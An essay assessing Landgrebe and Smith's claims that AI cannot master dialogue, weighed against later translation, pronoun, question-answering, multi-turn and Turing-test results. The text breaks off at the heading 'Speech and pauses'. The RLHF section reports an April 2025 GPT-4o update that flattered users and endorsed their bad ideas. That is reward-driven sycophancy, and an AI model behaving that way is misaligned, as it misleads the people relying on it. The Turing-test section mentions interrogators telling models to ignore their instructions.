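# Barry Smith's claims about what AI cannot do, 2019–2022, and how they have fared

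## What Landgrebe and Smith claimed between 2019 and 2022

Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who works on ontology, the study of what kinds of things exist, and its use in organising scientific data. Jobst Landgrebe is a scientist and entrepreneur whose German company, Cognotekt, has supplied AI systems for insurance claims, property management and medical billing since 2013, according to the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022). Since 2019 the two have argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. By AGI they mean a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the human world about as well as people do. Conversation is central to their case because they argue that general intelligence requires it and that, for mathematical reasons, no machine will ever master it. They still defend the thesis in *Why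 machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

Landgrebe and Smith's earliest joint paper on the subject, *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019, printed in *Synthese* in 2021), was narrower. It examined deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most recent AI, which learn from pairs of inputs and outputs. They named four conditions for success. The example pairs must exist, be in digital form, match similar inputs to similar outputs, and be numerous enough to cover the variety of cases that arise in use. Spam filtering meets all four conditions because people sort their mail in much the same way, but predicting the price of oil does not, because political and economic events bear no consistent relation to it.

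Where the conditions held, Landgrebe and Smith expected networks to beat people, and they thought motorway driving in ordinary weather and robot maintenance in nuclear plants would soon be possible. They did not expect the same for natural language, where they proposed giving the machine prior knowledge through logic and formal ontologies, an approach close to both men's professional work.

### The argument from dialogue

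The general claim of impossibility followed within months. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that first appeared online in June 2019, argued in four steps, which run as follows in the text of 2 December 2019:

1. No mathematical model can exist for the kind of behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. Therefore no computer program can implement such a model.
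3. A machine must be able to emulate human dialogue behaviour in order to have AGI.
4. Therefore there can be no AGI.

They defended the third step partly on practical grounds. Even a robot that only hauls goods would have to follow spoken instructions and heed warnings, and a machine that processes loan applications would have to understand what applicants write. They added that language is the primary medium of the human intellect.

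The move from the first step to the second depends on the principle that a computer can run only what mathematics can describe. Machine learning satisfies this principle without needing a human to design the equations, because an optimisation algorithm finds them. Landgrebe and Smith accepted this, and even counted it as an exception to the claim by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a computing machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. So they had to show that learned models, like hand-made ones, would fail, and they offered three "insurmountable hurdles".

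One hurdle is that no known type of mathematical model fits a dialogue. Landgrebe and Smith saw only two explicit ways to model a process that unfolds in time. Differential equations describe how a few quantities change together, as when heat spreads from a source, but a conversation involves too many quantities for anyone to write the equations down. Stochastic models describe processes with a random element. The family they considered most expressive, Brownian motion, which analysts apply to share prices, requires that each change be independent of the past, that the statistical behaviour stay the same over time, and that the value at time *t* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *t*. Dialogue meets none of these requirements. It also lacks the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the present state, because speakers can return at any moment to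 something from much earlier.

Landgrebe and Smith claimed that neural networks have the same limits as other stochastic models because they need the same assumptions. They mostly asserted this rather than deriving it. A neural network is a flexible function that an algorithm fits to data, and its construction does not require successive utterances to be independent or normally distributed.

Landgrebe and Smith also argued that no collection of examples could be large enough to train a machine, because what people say varies as much as everything else in human culture and behaviour. They dismissed the recordings that already existed. They considered interviews on YouTube too stylised, and the logs of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa "of zero utility" because they capture people talking to machines. They said the data would still be insufficient even with orders of magnitude more than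 Google had used to train its translation service.

The remaining obstacle Landgrebe and Smith described is what speakers leave unsaid. Their example was the sentence "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall." Between British tourists in France, it may express a worry about closing times at the Somme battlefield memorials. Between two Oklahoma truck drivers, it concerns the road from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana, and perhaps the traffic on Interstate 49. The listener supplies the unstated meaning from the situation and from experience. They argued that this interpretation happens inside the listener and leaves no direct record, so training data always lack the link between one utterance and the next. They concluded that a machine could never fully recover the implicit meaning from the explicit words.

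They also set out what a successful machine would have to do. If it met four criteria, they wrote, this would be strong evidence of AGI:

1. The machine converses convincingly for any length of time, and its human partner can pursue his or her own purposes without the "special effort" that dealing with a machine takes.
2. The machine does more than react to a human trigger, as it would in a string of questions and answers, and both sides behave as they would in a normal dialogue.
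3. The dialogue takes place in speech.
4. The machine sees its partner and responds to gestures and facial expressions as well as to words.

A chatbot that works only in writing fails the last two criteria, which concern speech and sight, however well it writes. Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machines would fail the first criterion, arguing that a machine has no personality or life history to draw on. They expected its conversation to stay static and its partner to have to make allowances for it. They thought machines would struggle even with the opening remark of a conversation, for instance when a robot police officer has to find the right words for shaken drivers after an accident.

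### How strong the claim was

In the dialogue paper, Landgrebe and Smith set consciousness aside and wrote that they were asking only whether machines could interpret complex texts and talk with people. They illustrated the difference with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in reply to the ones that come in. His replies satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, although he doesn't understand the symbols. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise run a program perfectly and understand nothing.

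Searle accepted that a machine could behave as if it understood, but denied that it would understand. Landgrebe and Smith said that they went "one step further", because they denied that it could behave that way either. They rejected "the very idea" that anyone could build a computer that emulates human conversational behaviour. Their claim is about what machines can do, so a machine's performance can refute it, whereas performance alone cannot settle a claim about understanding such as Searle's. In the dialogue paper they also made claims that performance alone cannot settle, tracing the machine's failure to its lack of intentions, a body and lived experience. But they expected most people to notice the failure itself rapidly in conversation.

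Large language models (LLMs) have since put the claim to the test. An LLM is a neural network that learns from very large bodies of text to predict the next piece of text from what comes before. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. When Landgrebe and Smith wrote, the state of the art was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They discussed it in a single paragraph, granting that it performed well on some basic tasks and noting that it did badly at answering questions.

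Landgrebe and Smith described any machine utterance as a prediction that depends on the earlier utterances and the context, whatever algorithm produces it. Their disagreement with LLM developers was over what scale could achieve. They wrote that the idea that proper use of language would emerge once storage and computing power passed some threshold would remain "a product of magical thinking" unless someone proposed a new type of mathematical model.

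Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility covered only the mastery of dialogue in its "full generality". They expected machines to be useful for stereotyped exchanges, such as booking a hotel room or a haircut, and thought this technology would satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests in the medium term. A competent booking agent is therefore not evidence against their claim. They also allowed that an entity without human biology might one day converse, if it had real intentions and evolved under enough pressure for long enough.

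In places, Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that modelling dialogue is impossible "given our current mathematics". This is weaker than saying that the hurdles are insurmountable, and it is harder to interpret than their other qualifications.

### From dialogue to complex systems

In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Landgrebe and Smith extended their case from conversation to all intelligent behaviour in an open environment. They divided the world into logic systems and complex systems. The parts of a logic system and the ways they interact stay fixed, so mathematics can capture its behaviour almost exactly. They classed a steam engine as a logic system, along with any neural network, even one as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A complex system, such as the weather, an animal or a group of children in a playground, gains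 and loses elements and behaves differently in different surroundings, and its statistics are too unstable for any sample to be representative.

They concluded from this that nobody could engineer even the intelligence of an insect. They applied the same reasoning to conversation, arguing that a model that learns from recorded conversations will fail in its next conversation or one soon afterwards, and in a way that shows it cannot meet basic human expectations. They called an agent that responds spontaneously over a longer period, as people do, "unreachable".

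Landgrebe and Smith made their fullest case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They reasoned that engineers could build an AGI only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves. They argued that no such model is possible for any complex system, including the brain and nervous system. By "impossible" they meant chiefly that mathematics rules out a solution, whatever the data or hardware, and they compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their conclusion covered any AI software that anyone might invent in future, and general cognitive performance even at the level of a crow.

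Simon (2023), who reviewed the book for the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, lists seven features that together make a system complex in its authors' sense:

- Its elements and boundaries change over time.
- Its elements interact in ways that depend on their kind.
- Several physical forces act in it at once.
- Averages do not predict its path.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
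- Its relation to its surroundings keeps shifting.
- Small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) illustrated the difficulty with a one-millimetre roundworm. Biologists had mapped the connections of all its 302 neurons but still could not model its behaviour.

The book's claims about brain emulation also bear on chatbots because it defines emulation as the imitation of an entity's behaviour, as Rapaport (2024) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, also quotes the book's statement that mastery of language is "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". The 2019 argument needed only the claim that it is necessary. On that claim alone, a machine could master conversation and still lack general intelligence, although the argument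 for impossibility would have lost its first step. Because the book also calls mastery of language sufficient, a machine that achieved it would be an AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's own standard.

Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their archived copy of the front matter announces the book for 12 August 2022, and a German bookseller gives the same date for the hardback. The university announced the book on 22 August, and the Blog of the APA featured it on 23 September. However, the copyright page gives 2023, and the blurb for the second edition places the first edition in the week of ChatGPT's release.

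In the University at Buffalo's summer 2022 announcement, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule*, Smith granted that GPT-3 produced convincing text in many fields. But he said its users soon found embarrassing errors mixed in, until the convincing passages looked like "clever parlor tricks". He said that overcoming the barriers to AI would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath."

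## Translation and the reading of written text

Landgrebe and Smith chose machine translation as their main example of what neural networks do with language. In *Making AI Meaningful Again* they examined the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most LLMs have used since. It had scored 28.4 for English–German and 41.8 for English–French on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches the wording of a human one. Those were the best results at the time, but Landgrebe and Smith called them low. They wrote that 75–85 was possible in theory and would match an average bilingual speaker. They blamed the shortfall on the method, which in their view captured the forms and order of words but not their meaning.

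### What a BLEU score measures

To compute BLEU, a program counts how many of the machine's single words, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation. This gives four proportions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, and the score is

BLEU = 100 × *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

The factor *BP* penalises translations that are too short. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the translation.

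Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday morning." Translation A reads "The committee will release its report on Friday morning," and translation B reads "On Friday morning the committee will release its report." Both are good translations of the same length as the reference, so *BP* is 1.

| Runs that match the reference | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
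| 1 word | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 2 words | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 3 words | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 words | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU | 59.7 | 0 |

A synonym lowers translation A's score by 40 points, and a change of word order reduces translation B's score to zero. In practice, evaluators pool the counts over a whole test set, so a score of zero is rare, but legitimate differences in wording still lower every score.

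Valid alternative translations also lower human translators' BLEU scores. Papineni and colleagues (2002), who introduced BLEU, tested a human translator on about 500 sentences. The translator scored about 35 against four reference translations and about 26 against two. More references make a high score easier, and the Transformer had only one. The test sets differ, so these figures cannot show that the Transformer equalled a human, but they do show that Landgrebe and Smith's range of 75–85 was never a sound measure of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith cited Papineni and colleagues for the definition of BLEU but gave no source for the range. They recognised that no system could reach 100, because a sentence has several valid translations, but they greatly underestimated how much this lowers scores.

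Human reference translations have since become an even weaker standard. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the references used in the 2022 to 2024 evaluations of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Expert raters had found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. For English–German, the human reference ranked first of 13 entries in 2023, but the two human references in 2024 ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Systems that ranked above those two references would have produced worse translations if they had copied them more closely.

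Newer metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, also perform poorly. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, checked six of them against human rankings of 2025 translations. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the best metric scored 5 for English–Chinese and 9 for English–Russian. Human judges are therefore needed to assess the quality of current systems.

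### What human judges have found

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report the broadest recent test in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They collected translations from 60 systems and had people rate the stronger systems in 16 language pairs. They used whole documents from news, social media, fiction, speech and other sources, favoured recent texts that the systems were unlikely to have seen in training, and chose difficult ones when they had enough material. For most pairs, bilingual raters marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The raters scored professional human translations the same way.

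| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that included one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM, equalled or beat it in ten. Landgrebe and Smith's standard was an average bilingual speaker, and machines now translate better than professionals for many languages. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith attributed machines' low scores to a lack of semantics, but they have since taken the view that translation doesn't need semantics.

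The results call for some caution because the professionals' work had not gone through the editing that a published or sworn translation receives, and because raters often disagreed. For English–Chinese, the correlation between raters was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports that agreement between raters is often low and varies a great deal by language, subject and rating method.

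Machines also remain weak for some languages and types of text. Kocmi and colleagues judged the Maasai output largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The raters also gave the human version less than 10 points, so this part of the test may be faulty. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce standard written Arabic. Speech was the hardest type of text, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts containing errors. Fiction scored highest, but the English material was two chapters of one amateur story, and counting errors does not measure how well a translation captures the author's voice.

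The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a newer test by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, collects texts that at least eight of ten leading systems mistranslate. Contributors submitted the texts together with rules for recognising the mistakes. On the 911 texts selected for evaluation, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules about 40% of the time. This figure doesn't measure performance on ordinary texts, since the contributors were looking for hard ones. But bilingual people can still find difficult texts easily enough that 260 contributors supplied 3,456 of them, in 109 languages.

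### "Mehl" and the loss of context

Landgrebe and Smith used a German surname to illustrate their claim that machine translation is shallow. On 7 January 2019 they gave Google Translate the sentence "Wir haben Mehl Befehl gegeben zu laufen", which means that the speakers ordered a man called Mehl to run. *Mehl* is also the German word for flour, and the program returned "We have ordered flour to run." They borrowed a similar example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which Google Translate turned "his car and her car" into "sa voiture et sa voiture". The translation loses the contrast because French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, not the owner.

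They explained the problem by saying that the Transformer compresses each sentence into a single list of 1,024 numbers, which discards all information about context. The Transformer actually splits a text into words and parts of words and gives each piece its own list of numbers, or vector. In the large version of 2017, each vector was 1,024 numbers long.

The network then updates every vector in the light of the others, through an operation called attention. From each piece *i* it computes a query vector *q*ᵢ, a key vector *k*ᵢ and a value vector *v*ᵢ. It compares the query of piece *i* with the key of every piece *j* and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

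*w*ᵢⱼ ∝ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The update for piece *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The network repeats this in many layers. The vector for "Mehl" can thus absorb information from "Befehl gegeben" ("given an order"), and people receive orders while flour does not. Whether the network makes that connection depends on what it has learned. Landgrebe and Smith came closer to this in a footnote, where they blamed a shortage of training examples with bare surnames in military use.

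They were right that the 2017 system translated one sentence at a time and so could not use the surrounding sentences. LLMs have largely removed that limit because they can apply attention across a whole document.

However, AI systems do not always use the context they have. One text in the collection of Zouhar and colleagues reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry*, a feminine word, although only men can hold the record mentioned in the same sentence. Landgrebe and Smith described this kind of mistake, and AI systems still make it in 2026, but only occasionally.

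### Pronouns

Working out what a pronoun refers to often takes knowledge of the world. Landgrebe and Smith gave this pair:

- "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow."
- "The cat caught the mouse because it was quick."

A reader who knows about hunting takes "it" to be the mouse in one sentence and the cat in the other. They wrote that neural networks could not make such inferences and doubted whether anyone could build the necessary knowledge into them.

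Later in 2019, in the dialogue paper, Landgrebe and Smith offered a harder pair of sentences: "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick," followed by "But the otter caught it because it was slow." On their reading, the salmon is both the quick animal and the slow one, since it outswims a smelt but not an otter. But the second sentence could also mean that the otter caught the smelt, and they concede in a footnote that this reading is "perhaps still possible". A test item needs one right answer, so this pair is of little use as a test.

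The cat and mouse sentences make a better test, and researchers already had a test of the same form. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011, using pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2023) reports that several systems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019, the year of both papers. Those systems were Transformers trained first on large bodies of text and then on similar problems, without anyone writing facts about predators and prey into them.

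Some of that success may have come from wording that gave away the answers. In 2019 other researchers built WinoGrande, a much larger set filtered to remove such clues. People scored 94% on it, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. The original sentences have also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Even so, the claim that neural networks cannot resolve pronouns of this kind was outdated almost as soon as it was published.

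### Answering questions

Landgrebe and Smith's best evidence that LLMs were weak was that GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly. A typical question was which US state is the largest by land mass. GPT-2 had to answer using only what it had learned in training.

The figure was correct but did not reflect a lasting limit. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger model of the same general design, reached 29.9% on the same collection of questions after seeing a few examples. Researchers then moved to harder tests such as SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which consists of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 models had got them wrong. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, again without a search engine. Much of this improvement came from scale, which Landgrebe and Smith did not consider a solution to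 the problem of language.

### Reliability

Landgrebe and Smith also argued that neural networks are unreliable by nature, a claim that has fared better. They wrote that a model will fail on data unlike its training data and give no warning, since it cannot detect its own failure. This was already doubtful as a claim about all such models. OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 gives the model's accuracy as 4.1% overall but 63.1% on the 1% of questions where it assigned its answers the highest probability, so the probabilities carried information about which answers to trust.

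Getting a model to act on that information is harder. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini declined to answer only 1% and got 75% wrong, while the newer model declined 52% and got 26% wrong. OpenAI attributed confident errors partly to tests that give credit for lucky guesses but none for admitting ignorance. The comparison suggests that training can reduce such errors, though it has not eliminated them.

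Models show the same weakness in translation. When Zouhar and colleagues told them which mistake to avoid in each text, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to work out for themselves what might go wrong, it reached only 13%. They could translate correctly in most cases but could not tell which mistake to avoid.

The complaint that networks are easily perturbed also holds in part. Landgrebe and Smith cited an image classifier that mistook a flagpole for a Labrador after a tiny change to the picture, and a question-answering system that gave the same answer when researchers cut the question down to the word "did?". Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in current LLMs when they asked them to choose the better of two Chinese translations and then swapped the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 51% of the pairs. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did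 so on 14%, which is much better but still high for a change that should not matter.

Networks also remain hard to explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the steps inside one of their models and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Networks still need huge amounts of data, as the results for Maasai suggest, but now it is mainly developers who must supply it. Landgrebe and Smith expected each new application to need its own large set of examples, whereas a user can now give an LLM a new task with a written instruction.

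Landgrebe and Smith concluded from these weaknesses that machine learning alone could not run "mission-critical" systems such as cars, nuclear power stations or intensive care units. Cars are the best test so far. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, published a study of 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver. They counted 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars also use detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and separate safety checks, so their record does not disprove the literal claim about machine learning alone. But Landgrebe and Smith added that any success of such models is "based on luck", and luck does not explain a safety record over 56.7 million miles.

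### The remedy of logic and ontologies

Landgrebe and Smith believed that only a hybrid system could handle real work with language. In their design, a program translates a text into logical formulas and simplifies them into a form that a computer can reason with. A theorem prover then checks which statements in an ontology, a hand-built description of the subject, follow from them. They had such a system in commercial use for car-glass repair bills. It compared each bill with the standard repair instructions, deducted items that did not match, and sent a person anything it could not interpret. They reported an error rate below 0.3%, against 0.5% for the best human performance, at a firm that handled some 70,000 of these bills a year.

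That is a good result for a narrow task, and LLMs still do not routinely hand over difficult cases. But the hybrid proved unnecessary for the abilities that Landgrebe and Smith thought required it. Kocmi and colleagues report that most teams in the 2025 WMT evaluation built their systems on LLMs. To improve on a single LLM's translation, Wu and colleagues had LLMs write eight successive drafts and then compare them in pairs, without using an ontology.

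Formal logic has been more useful for checking answers than for representing what a text means. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a neural network to propose proofs and the proof checker Lean to reject faulty ones. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a proof, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of a good translation.

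## Open-ended conversation

Landgrebe and Smith thought no mathematical model could handle dialogue, because each remark in a conversation can change what the next one means, whereas a translator works on a finished text. Two of their reasons concern predicting text from what came before and training with rewards, methods that LLM developers now use every day.

### Mary, Jack and the Markov property

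Landgrebe and Smith imagined a conversation between Mary and Jack. In round 7, Mary makes a remark that Jack can follow only by recalling something from round 3. The remark also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, so his answer makes sense to him but surprises her. Such a conversation lacks the Markov property, because what comes next depends on more than the current state. They concluded that machines could not keep track of a dialogue and would become less coherent as it went on.

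The simplest Markov model of text chooses each word based only on the previous one, using *P*(*w*ₜ | *w*ₜ₋₁). An LLM uses *P*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁), the probability of the next word given all the earlier ones that fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When it answers Mary's remark from round 7, its input still includes round 3. GPT-2 already worked this way, with a window of 1,024 words and parts of words. In the same paper, Landgrebe and Smith described GPT-2 as predicting a symbol from "the symbols preceding it".

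An LLM still counts as a Markov process if we take its whole context window as its present state. But that state then includes round 3, so the Markov property doesn't prevent the model from using that round. The objection works only against models whose state keeps too little of the past.

Jack's private memory is a different problem because it appears nowhere in the text. Neither Mary nor any model could predict his answer. Mary only has to respond sensibly once he has given it, and the same would be true of a machine in her place.

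### Losing the thread

LLMs can use everything in their context window, but they often use it badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models could solve from a single message and split them into pieces. In one school problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages, at most one piece at a time. Another LLM plays the user.

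"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower when the models received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it in one. On school maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 90.2 to 64.3. It scored 89.3 when it received the same pieces as a list in a single message, so splitting the tasks had removed little information.

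Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times to separate ability from reliability. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it. Splitting a task into two messages was enough to cause these problems, and models trained to reason at length did no better. Repeating all the earlier information in every user message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with a single message.

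The experiment compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show how much a person's performance would drop under the same conditions. Later work has found similar drops in models. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), they also occur on questions that require several steps of reasoning, even when the model can look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though this may be because follow-up questions are harder.

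Not every test shows a large loss. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well AI assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation as the conversation changes. GPT-5 was correct at all three stages in 76 of 100 cases, and it scored far higher for stability than Claude 4.5 Haiku and most of the open models.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame the loss on a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to intend, rather than on a lack of ability in the models. They report a method that reduces the loss significantly. Landgrebe and Smith made a similar point about people, who often have to correct an earlier remark when they notice that the other person has misunderstood it. Their Markov argument was wrong about what a model can represent, but they were right to expect trouble with long conversations.

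### Can anyone define a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that this works for the board game Go, where a machine can calculate the score. They argued that it cannot work for conversation because "it is impossible to define a meaningful reward" when nobody wins and a machine cannot score a reply.

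Developers got round this by having the machine learn the reward from people's choices. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the LLM learns to imitate them.
2. The LLM writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits these rankings.
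3. The LLM writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the LLM to earn higher scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In the second step, suppose people prefer answer *y*⁺ to answer *y*⁻ as a reply to prompt *x*. The reward model gives them the scores *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) and *r*(*x*, *y*⁻), and training reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

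The value of σ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers *y*⁺. If the model scores *y*⁺ one point higher than the other answer, the estimate is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores *y*⁺ one point lower, the estimate is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores towards the order that people chose. People only have to recognise the better of two replies, without defining what makes a reply good, and the reward model then scores new replies automatically.

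The idea predates Landgrebe and Smith's dialogue paper. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in September 2019, three months before the date on the dialogue paper. Landgrebe and Smith considered learning a reward from observed behaviour, but rejected it because too few patterns in dialogue repeat. A reward model can still work under these conditions because it starts out as a language model and can generalise to conversations that nobody has rated.

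OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, which it presented in 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed later that year.

A reward that developers can compute may still favour the wrong behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith pointed to this problem in XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose designers rewarded it for making conversations last as many turns as possible. They doubted that the result would impress anyone.

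OpenAI had the same kind of problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. People often like agreement, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to agree too much. The 2019 argument required the reward to be meaningless, but this case shows only that it can be seriously flawed.

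### Convincing conversation

The first of Landgrebe and Smith's four criteria is convincing conversation of any length, without special effort from the human partner. The best evidence comes from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both tried to seem human, and the interrogator then judged which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

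They first ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and online workers, and released those results in 2025. They then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some of the LLMs received a persona, an instruction to write like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

| Machine | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
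|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that most people would "rapidly sense" that something was wrong with a machine's conversation. After 15 minutes and a median of 22 messages per conversation, interrogators did no better than chance against GPT-5 and LLaMa. They recognised ELIZA in 83% of games, so they were not simply guessing.

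The results also count against their argument that a machine would need a life history of its own, since a short description of an invented person was enough. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine, probably because the training data contain so much writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. But the models did much worse without the invented persona, so they could not easily seem human without being told how.

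Fifteen minutes is far from "arbitrary length", and each message could contain at most 300 characters. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (Temtsin et al., 2025) argues for longer tests with voice and video. It cites an experiment in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten WhatsApp conversations of about seven minutes. The experiment was small and used an older model, but Jones and Bergen also suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass.

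LLMs have more trouble meeting the requirement that people need make no special effort. Laban and Hayashi found that the only way to get reliable results was to give the model all the information at once, which people don't normally have to plan for in conversation. So a user with a complicated task still has to make allowances for an LLM, even though it can pass for a stranger making small talk.

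### Taking the initiative

The second criterion requires the machine to do more than react. The Turing test provides little evidence of this, because the interrogator always sent the first message. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to voice systems and noticed a related weakness. The systems reverted to acting like assistants without a detailed role, so the researchers had to give them one, such as the speaker's mother asking about exam results.

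Some AI products now start exchanges with users. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, which researches topics overnight and presents the user with updates in the morning. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training chatbots to send follow-up messages, though only to people who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days. When these systems speak depends largely on a schedule or a company rule. Landgrebe and Smith's robot police officer would have to judge for itself what to say to shaken drivers, and when, and these products don't test that kind of judgement.

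### Speech and pauses

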